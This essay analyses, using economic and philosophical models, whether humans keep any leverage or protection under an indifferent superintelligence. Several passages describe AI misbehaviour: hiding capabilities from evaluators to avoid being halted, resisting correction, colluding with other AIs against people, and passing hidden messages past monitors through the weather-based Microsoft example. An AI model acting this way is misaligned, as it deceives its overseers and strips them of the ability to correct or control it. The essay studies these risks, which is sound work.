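The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, wax and rubber for export. They had better guns than most villages and could escape to the coast with whatever they stole. Villagers kept their stocks low and asked for payment in advance, often in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which they used before the caravan could take it back. Much of the rubber and ivory was still in the forest, so a raid on the village would not yield it. Caravans that had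 paid in advance also had a reason to protect the villagers who owed them goods.

In Thompson's version, the AI has to wait for the zinc after paying. If it gains 20 from trade and could gain 15 by using its attention elsewhere, it will pay in advance only if it values 20 later at least as much as 15 now, which means a discount factor of at least 0.75 over the wait. A less patient AI ignores the village rather than robbing it, because there is too little to steal.

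The model's payoffs suggest that people are better off here than under an AI that taxes them, though Thompson says the opposite. If the AI pays in advance, they get as much as they would from ordinary trade, and if it ignores them, they lose nothing to it. They do better because they can decide how much to produce before the AI acts, whereas they have no choices in the model's taxation case.

The argument assumes that nobody can force the miners to work, as slavery does. An AI that could guard the mine wouldn't need to pay for next year's zinc. Even an AI that couldn't stay might carry the miners off, as slave traders did. Leeson reports that credit was "not especially effective" against middlemen who wanted slaves, because villagers could avoid keeping rubber on hand but could still be captured themselves. Credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the nineteenth century,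 and became common only as the slave trade declined, after Angola banned slave trading in 1836 and slavery in 1858.

Villagers also benefited from competition between caravans. One traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth asked more than he could afford. Leeson notes that a single caravan could have left villagers barely better off than if they hadn't traded. A superintelligence without rivals could do the same.

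### What machines could get from the same ground

The taxing condition assumes that the AI needs living people to get much out of the town. Thompson sets s at what ruined subjects yield, but an AI with machines could use the land, ore and energy itself. If the machines yield r a year after running costs, r replaces s, and the condition becomes

d(S − r) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100 and T = 40, the required patience rises quickly:

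| What machines yield each year | Discount factor at which taxation wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 or more |
| 20 | 0.75 or more |
| 30 | 0.86 or more |
| 39 | 0.98 or more |
| 40 or more | None |

If r is at least T, people are not protected however patient the AI is, because it gets more in the first year by taking everything and at least as much in every later year. In the zinc town, machines yielded 200 tonnes a year after running costs, five times the tax.

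Patience can even make things worse if clearing the town uses up resources. Suppose clearing it takes 500 tonnes and machines yield 50 a year. With d = 0.95, taxation is worth 800 and replacement 550, so the AI taxes people. With d = 0.99, taxation is worth 4,000 and replacement 4,550, so the AI clears the town to gain 10 extra tonnes a year. According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires an AI that is shortsighted, beyond punishment and impossible to flee, but in this example an extremely farsighted AI would bring it about.

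Mohseni's bargaining model leads to a similar result. An indifferent AI at first gives people the share of resources that keeps their labour and institutions going, because it would be less productive without them. If that share is 10 per cent, the AI keeps 90 per cent of what it could produce by using all the resources at full productivity. Once it can produce more than that without people, it gains by no longer giving them a share.

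Thompson's partial answer is comparative advantage. The AI's computing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering or nanomachine design than in mining, and the value of those other uses should be subtracted from r. If the machines needed for the mine could produce 170 tonnes' worth elsewhere, r would fall from 200 to 30, and an AI with d above 0.86 would go back to taxing people. But this protects people only while machines are scarce. Binder expects humanoid robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars each if factories make as many of them as cars, and an automated economy could keep making more.

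Some governments already depend very little on their people's work. Binder points out that rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens, and often do. These rulers don't usually exterminate their citizens, perhaps because an oil field takes up little of the country. An AI that wanted all of the land would have less reason to leave people where they were.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but pollutes their environment, and suggests that they might pay it to stop. The worse the pollution, the more they would be willing to pay. But they can pay only if they own something the AI wants.

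### How people would live

If people stayed more valuable than machines, they might live under a patient ruler for a very long time. History gives some idea of how comfortable that would be. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, estimated how much of the available surplus elites took in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to India in 1947. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 100 when one person has everything. A society has to leave most people enough to live on, so if average income is m times subsistence and the elite is tiny, the highest sustainable Gini is

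100 × (1 − 1/m).

If average income is twice subsistence, for example, the maximum Gini is 50. Milanovic and colleagues divide the actual Gini by this maximum to get the "extraction ratio". It averaged about 77 per cent in the pre-industrial societies, compared with a little under 40 per cent in a typical country in 2000.

The figures can be turned into a rough standard of living by imagining that everyone outside a tiny elite had the same income. Real societies had more classes than this, so the last column is only an illustration:

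| Society | Average income, as a multiple of subsistence | Extraction ratio | Ordinary income, as a multiple of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.1 |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 113% | 0.9 |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 55% | 3.2 |
| New Spain, about 1790 | 2.5 | 106% | 0.9 |

Ratios above 100 per cent may be measurement errors. But Milanovic and colleagues also suggest that in Mughal India and New Spain (the territory around present-day Mexico), some people could have been expected to die of hunger or from forced and underpaid labour. Rulers can evidently maintain a system for generations even if some of the people in it die as a result.

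A superintelligence might take a larger share than most of these elites did. Milanovic and colleagues think that the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing limited how much elites took, and an AI with cheap surveillance would be less constrained by either. *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, which uses 41 sets of historical data, also finds that elites in colonies extracted more, and an AI with no ties to its subjects would be more like a colonial power than a local nobility.

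The English figures are more encouraging because ordinary people could live well above subsistence even though the elite took a great deal. An AI could make its subjects much more productive than eighteenth-century farmers, and it might let them keep some of the gain if good food and schooling made them work better. But it would have no reason to let them keep more than that required.

Subjects would also find it hard to overthrow such a ruler. Olson argues that people rarely overthrow a tyrant just because they would all be better off without him, since each rebel bears the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Tyrants more often fall for other reasons, such as a disputed succession, and an AI with backups would not need a successor.

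## What a bargain gives the weaker side

A superintelligence might prefer bargaining with humans to fighting them, but the bargain could still be terrible for humans. For example, an AI that was almost sure to win a war might make peace on terms that left humans only 1 or 2 per cent of what was in dispute. Philosophers were debating what the strong owe the weak, and what the weak can get from them, long before anyone thought of AI.

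In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind to ever make anyone regret harming them. He concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" (quoted in Zagorac, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*). Hume thought of justice as a set of conventions that people keep because they need one another's cooperation. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures could obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position, but would have no part in these conventions and get nothing from them.

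People might be in the same position toward a superintelligence, except that an indifferent AI would have no sympathy to make it gentle. Sympathy isn't very reliable even among humans. Hume wrote that Europeans imagined themselves this far above Native Americans and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

### What slaves could bargain for

The economist James Buchanan thought that even extremely unequal people could make a contract. *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), describes two people on an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, stealing the other's food and guarding their own, until neither can do better by changing the mix. Both could gain by agreeing to steal and guard less and produce more. Buchanan saw this disarmament as the first step toward law and property.

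If one person is much stronger than another, the stronger one might be able to kill the other but prefer to let them work and then take nearly everything they produce. Buchanan thought the disarmament agreement could then resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep somewhat more than bare subsistence. Both sides gain because they waste less effort on fighting.

In the zinc town, force gets the AI 40 tonnes a year and leaves the miners 30. If the miners agreed to work willingly, there would be 100 tonnes to divide. The AI would want more than 40 and the miners more than 30, so the miners would end up with between 30 and 60. With the cheap surveillance described earlier, the AI would already get 58 tonnes by force, and the miners could bargain for at most 42. The miners can offer only to end the waste that force causes, so the more efficiently the AI can coerce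 them, the less they can get by agreeing to work.

Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, explains that Buchanan considered slavery obviously unfair and wanted to explain such institutions, not justify them. But Buchanan also wanted everyone whose rights a reform affected to consent to it, and Meadowcroft argues that this would let slave owners veto abolition. Owners might agree if someone paid them, as the British government did when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The stronger side may also want to be given something before it recognizes any property rights. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan’s Theory*, quotes Buchanan's remark that agreement on property may be impossible "until and unless some unilateral transfers are made". An AI might refuse to respect people's ownership of their land until they gave it the areas with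 zinc deposits.

### Why the slaves would leave, and why they might not

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) imagines masters who realize how wasteful force is and offer to replace it with voluntary service. Both sides would gain, because the masters would save on guards and the slaves would escape the violence. But as Meadowcroft recounts, Gauthier thought the slaves would walk away as soon as the masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards.

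The enslaved miners gain from this bargain only in comparison with being coerced. If they agree to hand over 45 tonnes and keep 55, they do better than when they kept 30, but once the guards have gone, they can keep all 100. Gauthier argues that a bargain should start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, a condition he calls the proviso. Rational people would have good reason to keep a bargain that met this condition.

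This objection is convincing when masters can't easily regain their power, but a superintelligence might be able to. Suppose it could retake the town for 500 tonnes. With a discount factor of 0.99, 40 tonnes a year is worth 4,000 tonnes, so if the miners stopped handing it over, the AI would gain 3,500 by enslaving them again. The miners would know this and keep handing it over, even if they resented it and there were no guards. They could safely stop only if retaking the town would use up more than 4,000 tonnes.

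Gauthier says that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. Among humans, differences in technology usually fade as it spreads. A superintelligence's advantage might last or even grow, in which case the bargain could last too, though the miners would still not be serving willingly.

Buchanan replied to Gauthier that a slave has no workable way to leave. If the slave could not survive independently while the master was around, Buchanan saw no standard for calling the contract coercive. Meadowcroft objects that people could then leave an exploitative arrangement only with their oppressors' consent, and proposes adding a right of exit to the theory. Such a right would do little to help people if a single AI controlled everywhere they could go.

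Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, doubts that rational bargainers would adopt the proviso. One argument for it is that people would otherwise waste effort attacking one another to improve their position before bargaining. Koons answers that they could avoid this waste by working out who would do well in a hypothetical fight and dividing the gains accordingly. The weak would still get less, even without a fight. This seems to better describe how an indifferent AI would bargain, since it would have no reason to ignore its own strength.

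### A deal can be worse than life before AI

Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism if both do better than they would without each other. Many people hope that humans and AI will have such a relationship because they will need each other. Mohseni argues that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable, from four premises:

1. The relationship stays a mutualism only while people are better off than they were before AI. This is a definition.
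2. People are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it cares enough about them. Mohseni derives this from a model.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage. Mohseni assumes this.
4. AI continues to care enough only while someone reliably punishes versions that don't. Mohseni derives this from a model in which the versions that keep more resources spread faster.

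Mutualism with a very capable AI therefore lasts only while the AI cares enough about people, which requires someone to keep punishing the versions that don't.

People's leverage is what the AI needs from them and the damage they can do to it. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. This may be much less than they had before AI, because the AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy. Suppose their standard of living was 100 before AI and would fall to 50 without a deal. They would be right to accept an offer of 60, but would still be worse off than if they had never built the AI.

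In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If people get a share x, their standard of living is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productively they can use resources. Before AI, they had everything and s was 1, which gives about 0.63. AI makes people more productive, so they can live as well as before on less. They reach the old standard when sx = 1, or x = 1/s. With s = 4, they need a quarter of all resources.

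An indifferent AI gives people resources only to keep them useful. It has to leave them a certain share, say 0.1, to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If it does, it produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its output per unit of resources. If it takes everything and manages without people, it produces κθ, where θ is its independence, from 0 for an AI that can do nothing without them to 1 for an AI that doesn't need them at all. It therefore gains by giving people a share x only if

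κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

The share also has to be large enough to sustain people's work and restore their old standard of living. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

θ < 1 − max(sustaining share, 1/s).

With a sustaining share of 0.1 and s = 4, independence has to be below 0.75:

| AI's independence | Largest share it would give people | Their standard of living at that share, compared with before AI |
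|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 152% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 126% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 71% |
| 0.95 | No deal | Whatever they can keep without one |

In the last row, the AI would gain 5 per cent of its potential output by keeping people at work, but would have to give up 10 per cent to do so. Its capability, κ, makes no difference in any row, because an AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much with or without people's help.

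Even where both sides could gain from a deal, people might not get enough to maintain their old standard of living. Suppose failing to reach a deal would halve that standard. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would offer people only the 10 per cent that keeps them working, leaving them with 52 per cent of their old standard. In the model, this can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them. It is hard to see how such a dependent AI could hold out for those terms, but Mohseni simply assumes that bargaining power grows with capability. On one illustrative path with slightly different figures, mutual gain remains possible until the AI's independence from people reaches 0.67, but people fall below their old standard at about 0.34.

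### When the AI no longer needs people

An AI with independence of 1 loses something by leaving people any resources at all. It will do so only to avoid the damage they could cause if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction, γ, of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and shows that people can keep their old standard of living only if

γ > 1/s.

With s = 4, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's potential output. If the AI's independence were 0.9, it would still partly need people, so they would have to threaten only 15 per cent. Mohseni doesn't call a relationship based on threats alone a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

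How hard it is to maintain such a threat depends on how the AI grows. If an AI that could produce 100 units learned to get ten times as much from the same resources, people would need to threaten more than 250 units instead of 25. But if it grew tenfold by using resources in space that people had never used, people could live as before on 2.5 per cent of the new total, so they would still need to threaten only just over 25 units.

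People might want to stop the AI from improving before they lose their leverage, because it can't credibly promise to share fairly once it no longer needs them. In one of Mohseni's examples of this commitment problem, people stop an indifferent AI in 65 per cent of the possible later situations, even though continuing could have benefited both sides. If the AI cares about people at a level of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share rises to 86 per cent, because people already do so well that they have more to lose by continuing. The share is still 43 per cent at a care level of 0.99, and it reaches zero just above 0.995.

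People would also have to know when to stop. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about people. Suppose evaluators catch 30 per cent of attempts to hide, and continuing is worth 100 to the AI. Hiding is then worth 70 on average, so the AI will hide unless doing so uses up more than that. In Mohseni's model, when hiding is worthwhile and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide, and evaluators can't tell which ones are dangerous.

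### How much the AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI's care. Mohseni represents this by a number α, the weight the AI gives to people's standard of living, with 1 − α as the weight on its own goal. An indifferent AI has α = 0. Suppose an AI that doesn't need people and has all the bargaining power has already given them a quarter of the resources. A little more would benefit people at a rate of se^(−1), or about 1.47 when s = 4, and reduce the AI's output at a rate of κ. The AI will go beyond a quarter only if

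1.47α > (1 − α)κ, or α > κ/(κ + 1.47).

The required care is about 0.40 when κ is 1, 0.87 when κ is 10 and 0.985 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, but the required care approaches 1 as κ grows, whatever the units. The more an AI could do with each field, the more it would have to care about people to leave them a field.

This result requires what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, under which an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to people. If people's productivity always equalled κ, the required care would stay at about 0.73. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. When the AI's gains grew with its capability, 42 per cent of the combinations required care of between 0.9 and 0.9999, whereas none required more than 0.9 when the gains didn't grow. The percentages depend on the ranges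 Mohseni chose, but the contrast suggests that an AI without insatiable goals could be far from perfectly aligned and still leave people better off.

An AI may also care about the wrong thing. If it gave a weight of 0.9 to a measure of welfare, such as reported happiness, and only half of that measure tracked how people were doing, its effective care would be 0.82.

### Which AIs would spread, and which people would gain

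Caring about people can put an AI at a disadvantage among other AIs. Suppose two versions of an AI each grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and one gives people a quarter of its resources while the other gives them nothing. The selfish version will spread unless someone punishes it. In Mohseni's model, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the share that the caring version gives away. In this example, if the penalty removes half of the selfish version's resources, monitors have to catch it at least half the time.

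Using AIs as monitors makes this harder, because there are fewer honest monitors as selfish AIs spread. Suppose honest monitors catch 90 per cent of offenders when selfish AIs are very rare. Selfish AIs would then die out if they made up less than about 44 per cent of the population and take over if they made up more. One generous AI could not make up for the others indefinitely, because the others would keep growing faster while it gave its resources away.

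The argument depends on AIs spreading according to the resources they keep. Developers might instead choose which versions to copy, as breeders do, and Mohseni counts this as a kind of penalty. The argument also matters less for a single superintelligence that makes no altered copies of itself.

People could have to compete with each other too. If the AI needed miners but any group of miners would do, each group would underbid the others until it got no more than it would have without a deal. Koons considers a pledge to refuse unfair terms, and finds that people would be tempted to break it so that they could deal with those offering such terms. His solution is that those who keep the pledge refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. This could protect the miners only if those who broke the pledge couldn't meet the AI's needs on their own.

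A small group that controlled something irreplaceable could do much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI is indifferent, the elite stays above its old standard of living until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. To do the same when independence is only 0.5, the rest of humanity needs the AI to have a care level of 0.81. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed.

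Koons's work on coalitions gives one reason to take those assumptions seriously. In an example with three people who bargain separately, a fairness rule based on Gauthier's gives each person 2. If two of them form a bloc first, the same rule gives those two 3 each and the third 1.5. An AI and a human elite might form such a bloc against everyone else. A bargain between humanity and the AI could then look good on average even though most people lost.

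### Mitochondria, growth and law

Some very unequal partners stay together in nature. Mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, still provide energy inside our cells. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform the function it had needed them for. Domesticated animals can survive for longer, but they live on their owners' terms.

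Another objection is that AI will make the world so rich that supporting people would take only a tiny share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that growth could make people easier to satisfy, but growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. It may be a good reason to make an AI care a little about people, as long as the AI's own uses for land and energy don't grow even faster.

Mohseni concedes more to the objection that an AI might not want anything people have. If the AI did not need people, the mutualism would end. But people who could keep their old standard of living without a deal would become worse off only if the AI also wanted their resources or harmed them in some other way.

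The economist Robin Hanson hopes that people could live on income from what they own, under laws that both they and AIs accept. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce those laws after people lose their leverage. If an AI enforces them, people depend on the AI's goals, or on those of any small group that controls it. This is a serious problem for Hanson's proposal, but some enforcers might still protect people for selfish reasons.

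### A kind master

Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption, since satisfying them would take few resources. Mohseni agrees, but points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. If that ability had half the weight in their welfare, and full control would let them correct the AI half the time, an AI that was otherwise fully achieving its goal would need a care level of at least 0.5 to accept that control. If correction always worked, the AI would need a level of about 0.67, because it would be giving up more.

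The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even a caring AI would make people its slaves. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control and humans were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, as it pleases, in choices the other is in a position to make. It doesn't have to use this power. A slave whose master lets them do anything they like is still unfree, because the master could withdraw the permission at any time.

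Slavery in this sense does not require forced labour. An AI with no use for people's work would have no reason to enslave them in the ordinary sense, but it might still dominate them. The claim that humans would make useless slaves is therefore not an objection to Sparrow's argument.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. On Pettit's view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people it affects can challenge how it is used and stop it if they are not convinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them wouldn't solve this, because the AI could still harm them if it wanted to.

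Sparrow accepts that people might remain free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, since its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. Pettit suggests a practical test of freedom: whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

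One reply is that welfare matters more than this kind of freedom. If a benevolent AI could end hunger and most disease, the parents of a dying child might reasonably accept its rule, even knowing it could take everything back. Calling them slaves would also obscure how much better off they were than miners whom an AI worked to death. Sparrow admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular and regards the prospect as a threat.

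Concern for welfare is also a reason to worry about unchecked power. If a kind AI had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning against people, the chance over a century would be almost 10 per cent, and they would have no way to resist. If the AI were certain to stay kind, Sparrow would still call its subjects unfree, while someone who cared only about welfare might think they had lost nothing. The two views clearly differ only in that case, and people could have no such certainty about an indifferent AI.

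## Other AIs, reputation and stronger powers

An AI that needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them may still depend on other AIs. If shared rules protect its property, robbing people might weaken those rules, and other AIs might take the robbery as a warning about how it would treat them. The AI also can't be certain that nothing stronger exists. These reasons for restraint could benefit people even if they had no leverage over the AI.

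### Retiring among robots

Robin Hanson hopes that people could live on income from what they own, and he compared facing a future with superintelligent robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and laws that restrain thieves, and care much less about how the locals answer surveys on values. Hanson argued in 2009 that people should likewise worry less about whether AIs share their values than about whether AIs and people live under the same law.

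This works only if there are many AIs, none stronger than the rest combined. Each AI has to have its own property and need rules to protect it, and people have to own enough to live on. The most doubtful premise is that AIs couldn't rob people without endangering the rules that protect the AIs' own property.

Suppose that an AI would gain g by robbing people, that its future trade with other AIs is worth t, and that the robbery would add q to the probability of losing that trade. Restraint pays if

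qt > g.

In the zinc town, a patient AI would gain 18,000 tonnes by replacing hired miners with machines, if clearing the town took no resources. With trade worth a million tonnes at stake, the AI would leave the town alone if seizing it raised the risk of losing that trade by more than 1.8 percentage points. With trade worth ten million, the threshold would fall to 0.18 points. This reason for restraint could therefore grow stronger as AIs got richer, while most of the others grow weaker.

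Law works partly because a large group commits to siding with whoever is being robbed. An AI that wanted to rob people safely would first need a majority of AIs on its side, and any AI it approached might report the plot. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Among three equally powerful AIs, the plotter needs one ally and has a 95 per cent chance of staying undetected. Among 101, it needs 50 allies, and the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

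Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* makes a similar case for having many AIs that hold one another in check. A small player among many has an interest in upholding a framework that lets it benefit from the others' work. Its model is the United States Constitution, which limited officials' powers and set institutions against one another. But the Constitution is an awkward precedent for the weakest party, because its framers restrained one another while leaving slavery in place and requiring free states to return people who had escaped slavery in other states.

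### Rules for members only

Colonial powers also followed rules among themselves that did not protect the weak. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on how to claim land on the African coast, including a duty to notify one another. No African government took part. European powers then took most of the continent, which did little to endanger property rights in Europe.

AIs could rob people in the same way. If every AI expected the others to join in, q would be close to zero, and an AI that wanted to report the plot could only report it to other plotters. A sharp line between humans and AIs would make this easier, because each AI could be confident that the robbery would not spread to AIs. Separate laws for the two groups would create such a line, while a wide range of robots, enhanced people and mixtures of the two would blur it.

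The comparison with retirement also overlooks that pensions are safe partly because most workers expect to retire and so want the law to protect retirees. No AI expects to become human, but it might expect to become obsolete. If better models appeared every few years, even the strongest AI would want a rule that let those who had been surpassed keep their property. People could benefit from that rule too, unless the AIs wrote it to cover only AIs.

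Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to form a coalition that excludes people. They could examine one another's code or jointly build a system they all trusted, and people could do neither, so AIs with different goals might cooperate with one another but not with humanity. One reply is that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a language and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant, yet the courts mostly work. The comparison is limited, though, because lawyers are citizens themselves and voters can change the rules they work under.

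AIs might also cooperate without people noticing. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it could discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the hidden message. The experiment shows that AIs can communicate secretly, but not that they would choose to do so against people's interests.

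The closest form of cooperation would be a merger. Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) imagines one AI that wants paperclips meeting another that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them, they can rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants both products in a 60–40 mix. Alexander calls this a values handshake.

To see what the AIs might gain by merging, suppose two regions have 100 units of ore each. A unit from the first makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit from the second makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI took 60% of each region, the thumbtack AI took the rest, and they did not trade, they would make 180 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. A merged AI could make 200 of each. It would also not need property law between its former halves, so Hanson's argument would no longer apply.

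Even if the law held, people might own a shrinking share of the economy. If AIs' wealth grew by 20 per cent a year and people's by 10 per cent, people who started with half of all wealth would own about 1.3 per cent after fifty years. They would still be 117 times richer, and could live very well if they had kept their land. Shared law would therefore give people at most a comfortable life on a small share of the wealth, and only if they owned something to begin with.

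### What other AIs would infer

Even without a law against it, an AI that robbed people could also lose trade because others stopped trusting it. Whether they would stop depends on how many otherwise trustworthy AIs would rob people too.

Suppose that 10 per cent of AIs are predators, which rob people and will also rob any weaker AI. The other 90 per cent deal honestly with AIs, but a fraction f of them rob people. If an AI robs people, the probability that it is a predator is

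0.1/(0.1 + 0.9f).

| Honest AIs that would rob people | Chance that an AI that robs people is a predator |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 53% |
| Half | 18% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, other AIs learn nothing from the robbery, since they already thought there was a 10 per cent chance. Either robbing people or leaving them alone could persist as a custom. If few AIs rob people, one that does will alarm the others and make them less willing to do business with it, but if all of them do, an AI loses nothing by joining in.

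People draw similar distinctions. Hardly anyone worries that a pig farmer will kill people, but many would be wary of a neighbour who tortured cats for fun. The farmer has an ordinary reason for killing pigs, whereas torturing cats suggests cruelty that might extend to humans. An indifferent AI that cleared a town to get its zinc would look more like the farmer.

Breaking a promise would do more damage to the AI's reputation, because AIs rely on promises too. If it had guaranteed the town's safety and then destroyed it, its other partners would have good reason to reconsider their own contracts. However, an AI that wanted both the zinc and a good reputation could avoid giving people guarantees. The weakest AIs would have the most reason to worry, since they might be next, but their trade would probably be worth the least.

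Reputation would matter even less if AIs could read one another's code, because they wouldn't need to judge an AI by how it treated people. Reputation might protect people from broken promises and pointless cruelty, but it is unlikely to protect land that no AI has promised to leave alone.

### Treating the weak as one hopes to be treated

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge passed on a "meta-golden rule" from the statistician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. An indifferent AI would follow this rule only if it thought there might be a superior that would find out how it had behaved and treat it accordingly.

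Even a tiny chance of meeting a stronger civilisation might be enough reason for an AI to spare Earth. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If the stronger civilisation took everything from merciless AIs and nothing from merciful ones, an AI that cared only about how much of the Sun's output it kept would do better to spare Earth whenever the chance of such a meeting was above one in 2.2 billion. But an equally small chance of meeting a civilisation that punished AIs for wasting sunlight would cancel this out. Arguments that rely on such tiny probabilities can easily support the opposite conclusion.

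In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks stronger powers probably exist. He uses "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, gods or the operators of a simulation we live in. These beings might share norms, and a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms were and why it should follow them.

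These norms wouldn't necessarily protect people. Bostrom warns against caring exclusively about humans and other life on Earth. He suggests several ways the host might weigh interests, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy. People would count for very little if votes were based on energy. If the host consisted mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control and happened to share a goal, it might prefer that people failed to align their own AI.

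An AI's reasons to follow such norms could also disappear as it learned more. Bostrom notes that some of these reasons may depend on the AI being uncertain about its own position relative to others, much as people might choose fairer rules before learning their own place in society. An AI that searched the galaxy and found nobody stronger would have less reason to be merciful, unless it had already committed itself to following the norms.

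### Bargains without contact

Some writers think an AI could benefit from restraint even if it never met the stronger power. *The Hour I First Believed* explains this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can see that the other will cooperate only if they do, so both cooperate without communicating. This is called acausal trade. Similarly, a superintelligence might spare a small civilisation because it predicted that another superintelligence, in a universe it could never reach, would turn an uninhabited star into paperclips in return.

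As *Acausal Trade* points out, this works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. Alexander tries to get around this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God flips a coin and asks you for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, God gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50.

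Strong AIs might likewise give extra weight to the interests of the weak, because they would have wanted this if they had turned out weak themselves. Alexander imagines superintelligences everywhere agreeing on these terms and merging into one that maximizes everybody's welfare. If that happened, people would get far more than survival. Alexander published the idea on April Fools' Day and presented it half as a joke.

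But an AI that has conquered Earth already knows that it is strong. Like someone who can see that the coin landed heads, it can only lose by giving anything up, unless it decides by asking what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew. A comment on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* adds that nobody has a formal decision theory reliable enough to show that acausal trade works.

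Soares objects that even AIs that reason in this way cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. Suppose people release a locked-up AI because they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it will give them half the universe in return. It goes free whether or not it would keep the bargain, and it gets twice as much by cheating. It would have a reason to be honest only if they could tell honest AIs from dishonest ones. Soares thinks that people who understood AIs that well could probably build a friendly one instead.

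### Paying a simulated AI

David Matolcsi (2024) makes a more concrete proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If people build a superintelligence that shares their goals and spread through space, they could run realistic simulations of civilisations about to build AI. When a simulated AI took over, they would watch what it did. If it committed to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, they would give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before making the commitment, it would get at most a server to run on.

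An AI that had taken over the real Earth would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it puts that probability at s and cares only about how many planets it gets, sparing people gains it an expected 10s planets and loses it an expected 1 − s. It should spare them if s is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Soares had rejected a version in which people run the simulations with resources that the AI has left them. If the AI leaves them half the universe and they return 1 per cent of the total, it ends up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem because what the AI receives comes from other possible futures, in which people succeeded, and because people ask for one planet and offer ten.

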